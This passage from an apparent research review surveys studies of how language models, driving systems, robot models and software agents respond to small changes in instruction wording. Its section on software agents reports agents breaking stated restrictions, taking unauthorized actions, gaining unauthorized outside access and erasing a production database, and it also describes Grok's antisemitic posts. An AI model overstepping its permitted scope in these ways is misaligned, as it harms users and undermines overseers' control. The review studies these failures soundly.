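A model can also follow an unusual instruction and then abandon it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older open model, to interpret one word as another. In their running example, the model is told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then has to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over 870 ordered pairs of words, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and cut that of the word it replaced ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

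The researchers then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the question. "The letter eats crumbs", which agrees with the new meaning, had almost no effect. "The mouse eats crumbs", which follows ordinary usage, switched the model's preference back to "mouse", although such sentences had little effect when no instruction came first. The model had therefore registered the instruction and was able to apply it.

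It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. The instruction was about how to interpret "letter", and nothing in it ruled out using the word "mouse" for a mouse. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their task measures which word the model produces, while the instruction concerns interpretation. They also can't rule out that the model is simply more likely to produce words it has just seen. They tested only one model and did not let it reason before answering.

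### Instructions that run against training conventions

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tests models on instructions written to oppose habits the researchers had observed in SFT data, such as commenting code and dividing advice into bullet points. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models judge the responses, and in the researchers' checks these judges agreed with human experts about 98% of the time. The table lists the eight categories with the English scores of two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

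| Category | What the model must do | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question Correction | Point out that a question is faulty, for example because no option is right | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| Intentional Textual Flaws | Include a set number of typos or other errors | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Code without Comments | Write working code with no comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | Give long advice without lists or paragraph breaks | 21.7 | 57.9 |
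| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | Get exactly five of ten easy questions right, for example | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Instructional Induction | Answer a simple question that resembles a classic problem | 46.8 | 40.3 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | Obey the last of several changing requests | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Counterfactual Answering | Answer from a text that contains a false statement | 51.9 | 68.5 |

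The highest overall score was 75.7 in English and 76.5 in Chinese, both from OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting. Many of these requests are unusual in themselves and were not made by editing an ordinary one. Without an ordinary version for comparison, a low score is compatible with all three explanations, and the published errors by Claude Opus 4 contain likely examples of each:

- It went on summarizing a passage after a later line had replaced the summary with another task, as though it had missed the change.
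- It worked out that an empty cup weighs 75 grams, remarked that this was not among the options, and chose 45 grams.
- Asked for three typos in a sentence, it made four.

Other results suggest that the models usually have the necessary skills. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tried scored near or above 90, though with 32 attempts luck accounts for some of that. The English and Chinese halves of the benchmark are translations of each other. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.4 on Deliberately Incorrect Answers in English and 94.6 in Chinese, so it could plainly do that kind of task.

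Question Correction is a doubtful test of instruction following. A typical prompt lists four wrong options without requiring the model to choose one or allowing it to reject them all. A model that picks the option closest to correct has broken no stated requirement, though a user would prefer to be told that all four are wrong.

The researchers also ranked 15 models on both IFEval and Inverse IFEval. First and second places stayed with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but many others moved:

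| Model | Rank on IFEval | Rank on Inverse IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, direct | 7 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5 | 13 |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct is 13th in the chart but 15th in the paper's text. Every direct-answer model named in the chart fell, but so did GPT-OSS-120B and o4-mini, which reason before answering. The top IFEval scores are close together, so a small difference in score can move a model several places.

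Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps because a model can plan its response and check a draft against the request. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B's overall score rose from 40.3 to 54.2 in English and from 43.3 to 70.6 in Chinese. But the improvement came mainly from requests for odd formats, errors and false answers. The reasoning version did far worse on Question Correction in both languages. On Instructional Induction, which disguises a trivial question as a familiar problem, it did worse in English and somewhat better in Chinese.

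### Familiar problems altered by a phrase

In one Instructional Induction question, two friends run at different speeds to the end of a 400-metre path, and the task is to find how far each ran. Both ran 400 metres, but the wording resembles an exercise about speed and time. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a test from such problems in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. The test has 84 competition mathematics problems with an altered condition and 80 puzzles based on ten classics. One puzzle resembles the standard introduction to the Fibonacci sequence, but its pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and produced the Fibonacci sequence.

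The researchers asked another language model whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the altered condition, then calculated accuracy among only the responses that did. This can separate missing an edit from overriding it. The next table combines their published averages to show roughly how Qwen3-32B's attempts divide. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without extended reasoning, so the table compares both modes in the same model.

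| Problems and mode | Noticed the condition, right answer | Noticed, wrong answer | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered puzzles, no extended reasoning | 63% | 22% | 16% |
| Altered puzzles, extended reasoning | 37% | 59% | 4% |
| Altered AIME problems, no extended reasoning | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Altered AIME problems, extended reasoning | 26% | 51% | 23% |

On the puzzles, extended reasoning made the model more likely to notice the edit but much less likely to answer correctly. Lack of skill can't explain the drop, because the altered puzzles are easy and the same model solved about two-thirds of them without extended reasoning. In most of these failures, the model seems to have gone back to solving the familiar puzzle.

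The results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, are less clear-cut. The model noticed the altered condition less often when it reasoned at length, and an altered problem may be hard in its own right. One experiment does suggest that habit was an important cause of the errors here too, because full reasoning helped Qwen3-32B on the original problems but hurt it on the altered ones. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered problems and fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals.

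The written reasoning shows some of the ways this happens. Models reinterpreted a plain condition until it fitted the known problem, used only part of the instructions, or treated the unexpected wording as the user's typing error. Jang, Kim and colleagues admit that it isn't foolish to suspect an error when a famous problem contains one strange word. They therefore tried three hints, based on these patterns, that told the model to follow the problem as written. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still well below the score on the originals. There were only 34 altered AIME problems, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

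Reasoning often lowered scores, but not for every model. On the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3% to 52.8% when it reasoned at length, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 66%. Size made little difference among the Qwen models, since Qwen3-235B scored 38.0% with extended reasoning and the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 37.2%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has repeated the test on the reasoning models of 2026. Inverse IFEval shows that the problem persisted in a model released some months later, since GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored only 64.9 on the English Instructional Induction questions.

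## Small edits that should change little or nothing

A model could pass many of the tests in the previous section by changing its answer whenever the wording changed. Testers also need edits that should make little or no difference, to find out whether the model can tell which changes matter. The rephrasings in IFEval++ are edits of this kind, but they reword the whole prompt, so testers can't trace a drop in score to one phrase.

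### Six ways to ask for the same number of words

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* keeps the question and the required word count fixed and changes only the sentence that states the count. It uses 100 short questions, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counts every visible word, and a response passes only if the total is exact. The researchers tested thirteen models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and collected three responses to each version of each question. Responses from two Gemini models were about three words long whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how the researchers saved them, so the main results cover the other eleven models. In the table, N is the target, and the differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

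| Instruction | Exact count | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | −20.5 |

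The difficulty of exact counts is a poor explanation for the drops. The models failed even the plain request half the time, but the count is equally hard to hit under all six wordings. Chance is also a poor explanation for the larger drops, because the plain request scored 49.2% on a second run.

The wordings are not especially obscure, either. Five people judged whether the plain request, the worst wording in the table and four other wordings required an exact count. They answered yes at least 90% of the time for each wording. They all said yes to "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models followed it 12.2 points less often than the plain request.

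### Why negation is only part of the explanation

The three wordings with large drops all contain "not", "never" or "avoid", which makes negation an obvious suspect. But "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" is also negative, and it did as well as the plain request. As a further control, the researchers wrote two longer positive sentences and tested them on the nine models whose settings they could match to the first experiment:

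| Instruction | Exact count | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% | |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% | −21.1 |

The sentence that ends with the number contains no negation, but it scored only 2.9 points above the "avoid" sentence. It scored 18.2 points below the plain request, but that gap isn't purely an effect of position, because the sentence is also much longer. It scored 11.5 points below the other long positive sentence.

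The wordings that lowered scores differed by model. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the number came last, but scored 83.0% when the wording used "avoid". Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% to 21.7% when the number came last and to 5.0% with "avoid".

The scores also follow a pattern that the researchers did not test. Every sentence with the unbroken phrase "exactly N words" scored within seven points of the plain request. The rest, including four more "avoid" and "except" wordings, all lost at least 8.6 points. Models may have seen that phrase often in training and so handle it better than its equivalents.

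"Avoid" also lowered average compliance across six models when the requirement was to use a keyword exactly once, from 77.4% to 44.3%. Almost all the extra failures left the keyword out, as if "avoid" applied to the keyword itself. When the requirement was a strict JSON format, average compliance rose with "avoid", from 13.1% to 20.6%, because GPT-4o mini went from 7.0% to 55.0%. Without that model, the average would have fallen slightly.

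### Trivial bans and much shorter answers

Banning something trivial, such as commas, changes the task but should hardly affect the quality of an answer. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) took 40 questions that call for a detailed answer, such as how vaccines work, and added one of eight bans. Six bans were on commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", and linking words such as "however". The other two combined the comma ban with the ban on either colons or lists.

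A judge model then read the answers written with and without the ban side by side, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly it covered the topic. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ban lowered the scores of seven instruction-tuned models by 17% to 48%. The paper's headline range starts at 14% because it includes a result from a different judge. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answers were written under a ban, found similar losses in the three models they assessed.

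The researchers ran the same test on the base versions of three models. "Unrestricted preferred" is how often the judge favoured the answer written without the ban.

| Model | Change, base | Change, tuned | Unrestricted preferred, base | Unrestricted preferred, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% | 59% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% | 55% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | −48% | 45% | 100% |

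Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates the weakness. They think a model learns a few templates for good answers and falls back on a minimal one when a ban blocks something the templates use. The evidence is strong for Qwen but weak for Mistral. Some individual bans hurt the base models about as much as the tuned ones. Banning "the" caused losses of 23% and 24% in the base versions of Llama and Mistral, compared with 24% and 20% in the tuned versions. The researchers also published no figures on how often the base models obeyed the bans, and a ban that a model ignored would not be expected to worsen its answer.

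Some loss would be reasonable, because writing well without commas takes skill. To see how much was avoidable, the researchers had the tuned models answer freely and then rewrite the answer to obey the ban. Llama's answers kept 96% of their original length this way, compared with 49% when the ban came with the question. Mistral's kept 91% rather than 52%, and Qwen's 59% rather than 13%. Llama and Mistral could therefore write long answers under a ban, so their short ones look like over-reaction. Qwen may also lack some of the skill. The experiment covered only ten questions and two bans, and it measured length rather than quality.

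The semicolon ban is a clearer example than the comma ban, since most writers could easily do without semicolons. The tuned models' performance still fell by 13% (Mistral), 26% (Llama) and 42% (Qwen).

An obvious objection is that these bans are artificial, since hardly anyone wants an explanation of gradient descent without commas. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reply that the bans are stress tests, like an extreme load on a bridge. They also tried four requests that businesses do make:

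| Request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone | −13% | −20% |
| Skip openers such as "Certainly!" | −18% | −40% |
| Hedge instead of making definite claims | −26% | −27% |
| Use plain language | −33% | −50% |

The results for plain language are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, simpler answers are supposed to leave out some detail. A model might also reasonably take a request to skip the opener as a hint to be brief. The losses from asking for a professional tone are harder to justify. The test covered only two models, both from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

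### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave models the same multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and asked them to answer with only the label. Across 20 instruction-tuned open models, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaged 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model varied by only about one percentage point, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 80.6% with numbers to 8.4% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim used compressed versions of the models, which may have made them less reliable, and ran the largest on only 5% of the questions.

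Scores fell because the models often used a label that wasn't on the list, not because they had lost the knowledge needed to answer. A response counted only if it matched the right label exactly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, the models gave a permitted label 99% of the time when the labels were numbers, 51% when they were letters and 44% when they were Roman numerals. Many of the invalid responses were digits.

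Suppose an edit changes the answer labels from numbers to letters, and a model answers "2" when the instruction asks for "B". A tester could call this over-reaction, because a trivial edit lowered the score, or under-reaction, because the model gave the answer that suited the numbered version. Comparing only the scores would reveal the over-reaction but miss the under-reaction.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help. Lim and Lim also compared five of the models with their base versions, with and without worked examples. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label types in only five. They attribute the preference for numbers to pre-training. Unlike in the experiment with bans, then, instruction tuning seems to have left an existing weakness in place.

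### Has sensitivity to formatting and paraphrase shrunk?

In the best-known early study, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied formatting choices such as separators, capitals and spacing, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls purely spurious. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 points, and neither larger models nor instruction tuning removed the problem. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still found shifts of 30 points from changing the separator between worked examples. The two studies used different tests, so the smaller figure doesn't show that models have improved.

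Some of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. When Gemma-2 was scored on a set of science questions by the probabilities it assigned to the options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%. When another model judged its written answers instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found, in 140,000 responses from four models, that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could parse the answer.

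A model's average score can stay stable across prompts even when it gets individual questions right with some prompts and wrong with others. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each of six tests, and a model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 prompts on only 73% of them. A lenient judge also doesn't help when the format is itself the requirement, since a nine-word answer to a request for exactly eight words is wrong.

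Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the effects of paraphrasing on a model's answer and on its output format separately. They asked eight small open models to classify news items and return the result as JSON, using one original prompt and three paraphrases. Qwen2.5-7B's category under each paraphrase matched its category under the original about 95% of the time, but the share of its responses containing valid JSON fell from 98.6% to about 31% under two of the paraphrases. Mistral-7B's share of responses with valid JSON stayed between 96% and 98% under all four prompts.

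The paraphrases differed slightly in meaning from the original prompt, which says that one field must be "a list". The two paraphrases that Qwen had trouble with are the two that omit this word. In the failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen wrote that field as loose strings instead of a list. The response was still invalid JSON, but the change in wording was less harmless than it looked. The missing word doesn't explain Llama-3-8B's failures, since that model also did badly on the paraphrase that kept it. The researchers limited responses to 150 tokens, so some may have been cut off.

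Paraphrase doesn't always have a measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to protect, such as a dog and a watercolour caught in the rain, and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. Recent models may therefore be fairly stable in what they choose but still unstable in how they meet exact format requirements. Showing that sensitivity has shrunk would require testing the same edits with the same scoring method across several generations of models, which none of these studies does.

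### Do over-reaction and under-reaction go together?

Few studies test the same models for both over-reaction to harmless edits and under-reaction to edits that change the meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, did so by making both kinds of edit to programming prompts and collecting 11,853 responses from six leading models of the time. They ran each program against the tests for the original task, so a pass after a meaning-changing edit showed that the model had still solved the original task. The models often ignored both kinds of edit. Even with 90% of the prompt deleted, 85% of responses passed the original tests, which suggests that the models recognized familiar problems from fragments. In this setting, under-reaction was the more obvious fault. The pooled figures don't show whether the models that under-reacted most also over-reacted most.

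Ceron and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrases and reversals of political statements on the same models. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that larger models were more robust but still had trouble with reversals in particular. Ceron and colleagues measured the opinions models expressed, so their results may not carry over to how well models meet constraints.

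The Qwen3.5 results from Farajidizaji and Raina suggest that the two faults do not always increase together. The smallest models were generally the most likely to stick to the usual answer, but the middle-sized ones varied most between equivalent wordings. This is partly because a model that fails under every wording has no room to vary. Lower variation after contrastive instruction tuning, or any similar method meant to make models respond alike to equivalent instructions, could therefore mean that a model now succeeds under every wording or that it fails under every one.

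No study found by early October 2026 reports whether models more prone to one of the two faults are also more prone to the other. Testing this would require making both kinds of edit to the same instructions and scoring each kind separately.

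## Instructions that govern actions, in tests and in deployed systems

Instructions can also determine where a car turns, which object a robot moves or which files a program deletes. The same definitions apply, with A(x) now the set of acceptable actions. Failures are harder to interpret than in text because a system may identify the requested action correctly but lack the skill to park a car or grasp a bottle.

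### Incompatible requests in the same driving scene

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives driving systems built on language models two incompatible requests in the same scene. Its main part has 64 such pairs, set in CARLA, a driving simulator. Some examples:

| What differs | One instruction | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Turn left at this intersection. | Go straight through this intersection. |
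| Permission | Safely pass the slow truck. | Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck. |
| Object referred to | Park in space B204. | Park in space B205. |
| Order | First visit B208, then go to F206. | First visit F206, then go to B208. |

Both runs start from the same position, with the same traffic and sensor setup. A program then checks what the car did. To park successfully under the default rule, the car must be inside the right space, be within 15 degrees of the correct heading, and stay almost motionless for three seconds. A run fails if the car also satisfies the other request, so a single drive can't pass for both requests.

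Each request comes in three equivalent wordings, so each system has 384 runs and 192 attempts at a pair. The last column shows paired success.

| System | Single requests completed | Pairs completed |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24% | 0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07% | 1.04% |
| SimLingo | 7.81% | 1.04% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1.82% | 0% |
| OneVL | 0.52% | 0% |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0.26% | 0% |

The researchers emphasize that 93.2% of the successful runs had no successful counterpart. The systems' low success rates explain most of that figure. If a system completes 8% of requests and its successes fall at random, about 92% of them will lack a successful counterpart. LMDrive looks more like a system with fixed habits, since it completed 14 of the 128 requests under all three wordings and never completed the opposite request. The lack of opposite pairs could still be chance, because 14 requests picked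 at random from the 128 would have a 45% chance of containing none.

The low single scores may have little to do with language. Several systems ran with cameras and controllers that differed from their original setup, and some tasks may be too hard. According to the paper's main text, a reference driver with access to the hidden targets completed both requests in every pair, but the appendix describes live checks of only 47 targeted cases in CARLA.

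Stronger evidence of under-reaction comes from a part of the benchmark in which systems only predict a path through a recorded scene. On scenes from a Waymo dataset, the system DriveMA-2B met 38.38% of individual requests but met both requests in only 1.24% of pairs. If success on one request were independent of success on the other, it would have met both in about 15% of pairs, or fewer if one request in each pair was much harder. In a separate set of 441 pairs from the same dataset, the two reference paths were 3.96 metres apart on average, but changing the request moved the paths predicted by four systems by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres.

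Ordinary driving scores don't reveal this problem. In 30 further pairs in reconstructions of real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never collided or left the road and scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress along the reference route, but it completed none of the pairs. In one scene it made full progress under both instructions but stayed in its lane when the passenger asked for a lane change. Across the eight systems tested on these roads, only one of 240 attempts at a pair succeeded.

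Rewording seemed to matter too. No system completed both requests in any CARLA pair under all three wordings. SimLingo completed 15 requests under at least one wording but failed nine of them under another. For Alpamayo 1.5, the corresponding share was 75%. But the researchers ran each wording only once, so they can't separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs.

### One placement, described from either side

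*Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording more directly, using simulated robot arms. It covered three models that generate a robot's actions along with predictions of what its cameras will see: NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano and Cosmos3 Edge, and FLUX 3 Action from Black Forest Labs. Each model attempted 12 placements from eight starting positions under three wordings, for 864 runs in total.

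One of the placements was to put a mustard bottle to the right of a box of raisins. Two of the wordings told the robot to move the bottle, one "so that the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box" and the other "so that the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". Both describe the same final arrangement.

A placement counted as stable if the requested arrangement held for one second, with the object supported, nearly still and free of the gripper. Models achieved this 12.2 percentage points more often when the wording described the position of the object to be moved (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). Three of the 12 arrangements already held at the start and so contributed nothing to the gap. For the mustard bottle, models succeeded in 20 of 24 runs under the first wording and two of 24 under the second.

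The study can't show which part of the wording caused the difference. Describing the box's position instead of the bottle's also changes "right" to "left", so the order of the objects and the word for the relation always change together. The gap also varied. When the task was to put a cube behind a bowl, Nano never succeeded with the first wording but succeeded in seven of eight runs with the second.

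Some of those successes may be false, because the score doesn't check which object moved. In at least one of them, the robot moved the bowl instead of the cube. Overall, the robot achieved a stable placement at some point in 43.2% of runs, but had one at the end in only 21.8%.

Abbas and colleagues tested the models' language components separately on ten of the placements to find out whether the models had misunderstood the words. Given only the text, FLUX's component interpreted all ten instructions correctly under the first wording but only four under the second. It reversed the relation in all six errors. For example, it took the mustard instruction to mean that the bottle should go to the left.

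The same explanation fits Nano's results less well. Its language component interpreted all 20 instructions correctly from the text, yet the robot's success with the mustard bottle fell from eight of eight runs to none. Adding camera images introduced some errors under the second wording, so Nano may lose the correct meaning when it combines the instruction with the images, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

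### Permissions and restrictions for software agents

A software agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands or read a mailbox. Its instructions often set limits as well as goals. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect such limits, using 30 security tasks in which the agent has to recover a secret code. Each task has two versions with the same target, login details and objective. One version allows any method, and the other forbids the only method that works.

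For example, in one task the agent has an ordinary account on a helpdesk website and must find out whether that account can reach a code in a restricted ticket. The agent can succeed only by assigning the ticket to itself, but the restricted version of the instruction includes a requirement to avoid changing who owns a ticket. An agent that submits the code anyway has under-reacted, because its actions are acceptable only under the unrestricted instruction.

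The table shows five of the eight models the researchers tested. Its last column also counts forbidden actions that did not lead to a submitted code.

| Model | Submitted the code, unrestricted | Submitted the code, restricted | Any forbidden action, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 45.0% |
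| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% |

The restriction clearly had an effect, especially on Opus 4.8, but no model followed it every time. The figures in the last column are probably too high because they rely partly on a judge model. A human expert reviewed 50 runs in which that judge had found a violation and agreed on 36. These tasks also put agents under unusual pressure, since they offer no permitted way to succeed.

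ScopeBench also states each restriction in two ways, as a casual message and as a formal brief. Averaged over all eight models, the violation rate differed by only 0.4 points between the two versions. Opus 4.8 broke the casual version 11.1 points more often, while some other models broke the formal one more often. The researchers warn that the versions differ in more than wording, because the formal one adds explicit rules and the casual one sometimes includes extra guidance. The results for individual models are also imprecise because there are only 30 tasks.

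Another design removes the statement of a limit altogether. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 76 harmless tasks with and without a block of text headed "Scope of consent". The rest of each prompt was identical. Without the block, the agent took an unauthorized action more often with all three of the models that the researchers ran inside it:

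| Model inside Claude Code | With the block | Without the block |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The block gives the agent information, so the comparison measures the benefit of stating a limit, not sensitivity to its wording. The effect may also be smaller in general. For GLM-4.6, it shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 points in a broader set of tasks that also varied four other features. The software around the model mattered more. On the broader set, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing.

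*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested 240 requests, each written in precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same minimum set of tools. Seven models stayed close to that minimum when the request was precise, but used about 2.7 times as many tools when it was vague. For example, an agent asked to check a balance might also retrieve the user's transactions and card details. Whether this is over-reaction is debatable, since a vague request can reasonably invite a broader search. The researchers acknowledge that their standard, which permits only what the words literally require, may differ from what a user wants.

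*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures paired success on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. The one difference between the tasks may be in the instruction, the available tools or the data that the agent finds, so the overall score doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

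None of these tests isolates a small change to a permission, such as replacing "read" with "edit" or "this folder" with "only this folder". Some test designers assume that such choices matter. The design notes in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) recommend replacing "do not send anything" with a request for a draft to review before anything goes out, because explicit bans suppress the behaviour that the test is meant to provoke. This assumption is a reason to test small changes to permissions, but it is not experimental evidence that they matter.

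### System-prompt lines and incidents in deployed systems

In July 2025, xAI published an account of how particular lines in a system prompt had affected a public assistant. Its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise for Hitler. In a statement on 12 July, the company blamed an update to the code around the model, which had been active for 16 hours, and not the model itself. It said that it had run experiments, including ablations (removing parts of the prompt to see what changes), and had traced the behaviour to three instructions:

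- to speak bluntly, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to reflect the tone and context of the post that Grok was answering
- to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to favour engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread. If so, Grok over-reacted, because instructions largely about style changed what it would assert. The experiments make the account more informative than a description of the incident alone. But xAI did not publish failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed. The lines were also whole instructions, so the episode provides little evidence about the effect of near-identical wordings.

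Incidents in which agents exceeded their authority are even harder to use as evidence about wording. Qu and colleagues cite a coding agent that erased a company's production database and its backup during a migration in 2026. Caldwell and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that agents under evaluation had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The agents in such cases may have misread their instructions, but they may also have received no clear limit, failed to realize that an action would cross one, or understood the limit and crossed it anyway.

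ScopeBench contains likely examples of that last possibility. In 46 restricted runs, the agent obtained the code by a forbidden route and then did not submit it. The researchers describe a recurring pattern in which the agent recognized that it had gone out of bounds and began looking for a permitted route. An incident report that recorded only the forbidden action would not distinguish such a run from a misreading. An investigator would have to repeat the task several times, changing only the wording, to show that the wording was responsible.

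## What instruction-tuning corpora contain and what their filters remove

One proposed explanation for under-reaction is that models see few contrast pairs in training. Yang and colleagues made this argument when they introduced FGIV, and cited Evol-Instruct and Conifer as methods that overlook such pairs. Conifer is a collection that arranges related requests into a conversation running from easy to hard.

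Yang and colleagues did not report how many contrast pairs any existing corpus contains. They plotted embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) for their own data, and the edited instructions landed close to the originals. This shows that their method produces instructions with similar embeddings, but it doesn't show that other corpora lack them. The argument that they do therefore depends on how the usual ways of building a corpus treat two nearly identical instructions.

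### A filter based on shared words

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write its own training data, starting from 175 tasks written by people. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight existing instructions, six written by people and two by the model, and had it produce new ones. To encourage diversity, they kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. The finished collection has 52,445 instructions with an average length of 15.9 words.

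ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the similarity is usually calculated as 2L/(m + n). The text-message request described earlier has 22 words, and changing "polite" to "casual" leaves 21 of them in place. The similarity is 42/44, or about 0.95, so the filter would drop whichever version came second.

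The next table applies the same formula to some of the invented pairs from the first section. It also shows the result with a looser threshold of 0.85.

| Pair | Same requirement? | Similarity | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message: "Be polite" or "Be casual" | No | 0.95 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Correct the spelling, or only the spelling, in this letter | No | 0.92 | Dropped | Dropped |
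| Write at least, or at most, 400 words on sleep | No | 0.86 | Dropped | Dropped |
| List three, or four, risks of the plan | No | 0.83 | Dropped | Kept |
| Put the evidence before the conclusion, or the reverse | No | 0.67 | Kept | Kept |
| Write at least, or no fewer than, 400 words on sleep | Yes | 0.67 | Kept | Kept |

With the 0.7 threshold, the filter keeps "no fewer than 400 words" alongside "at least 400 words", which means the same thing, but drops "at most 400 words", which changes the requirement. The pairs in the table that survive do so only because they are short. If the same changes occurred inside a 16-word instruction, about the average length in the collection, the filter would drop every pair. When two instructions have equal length and differ only by substituted words, the filter keeps both only if more than 30% of the words differ, or at least five words out of 16.

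The Self-Instruct filter compares only instructions, so small differences in wording can still appear in the separate inputs that many tasks have, such as a passage to summarize. For example, an instruction to write an essay of a given length could have "at least 400 words" as one input and "at most 400 words" as another. However, nothing in the procedure encourages GPT-3 to write such inputs.

The filter can only remove contrast pairs that GPT-3 wrote. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.7 discards about half of all generated instructions, but that half includes repeats and paraphrases as well as any contrast pairs, and nobody has published a breakdown. If a model asked for new tasks seldom produces contrast pairs, they are scarce mainly because of how the instructions are generated, and the filter is a minor cause.

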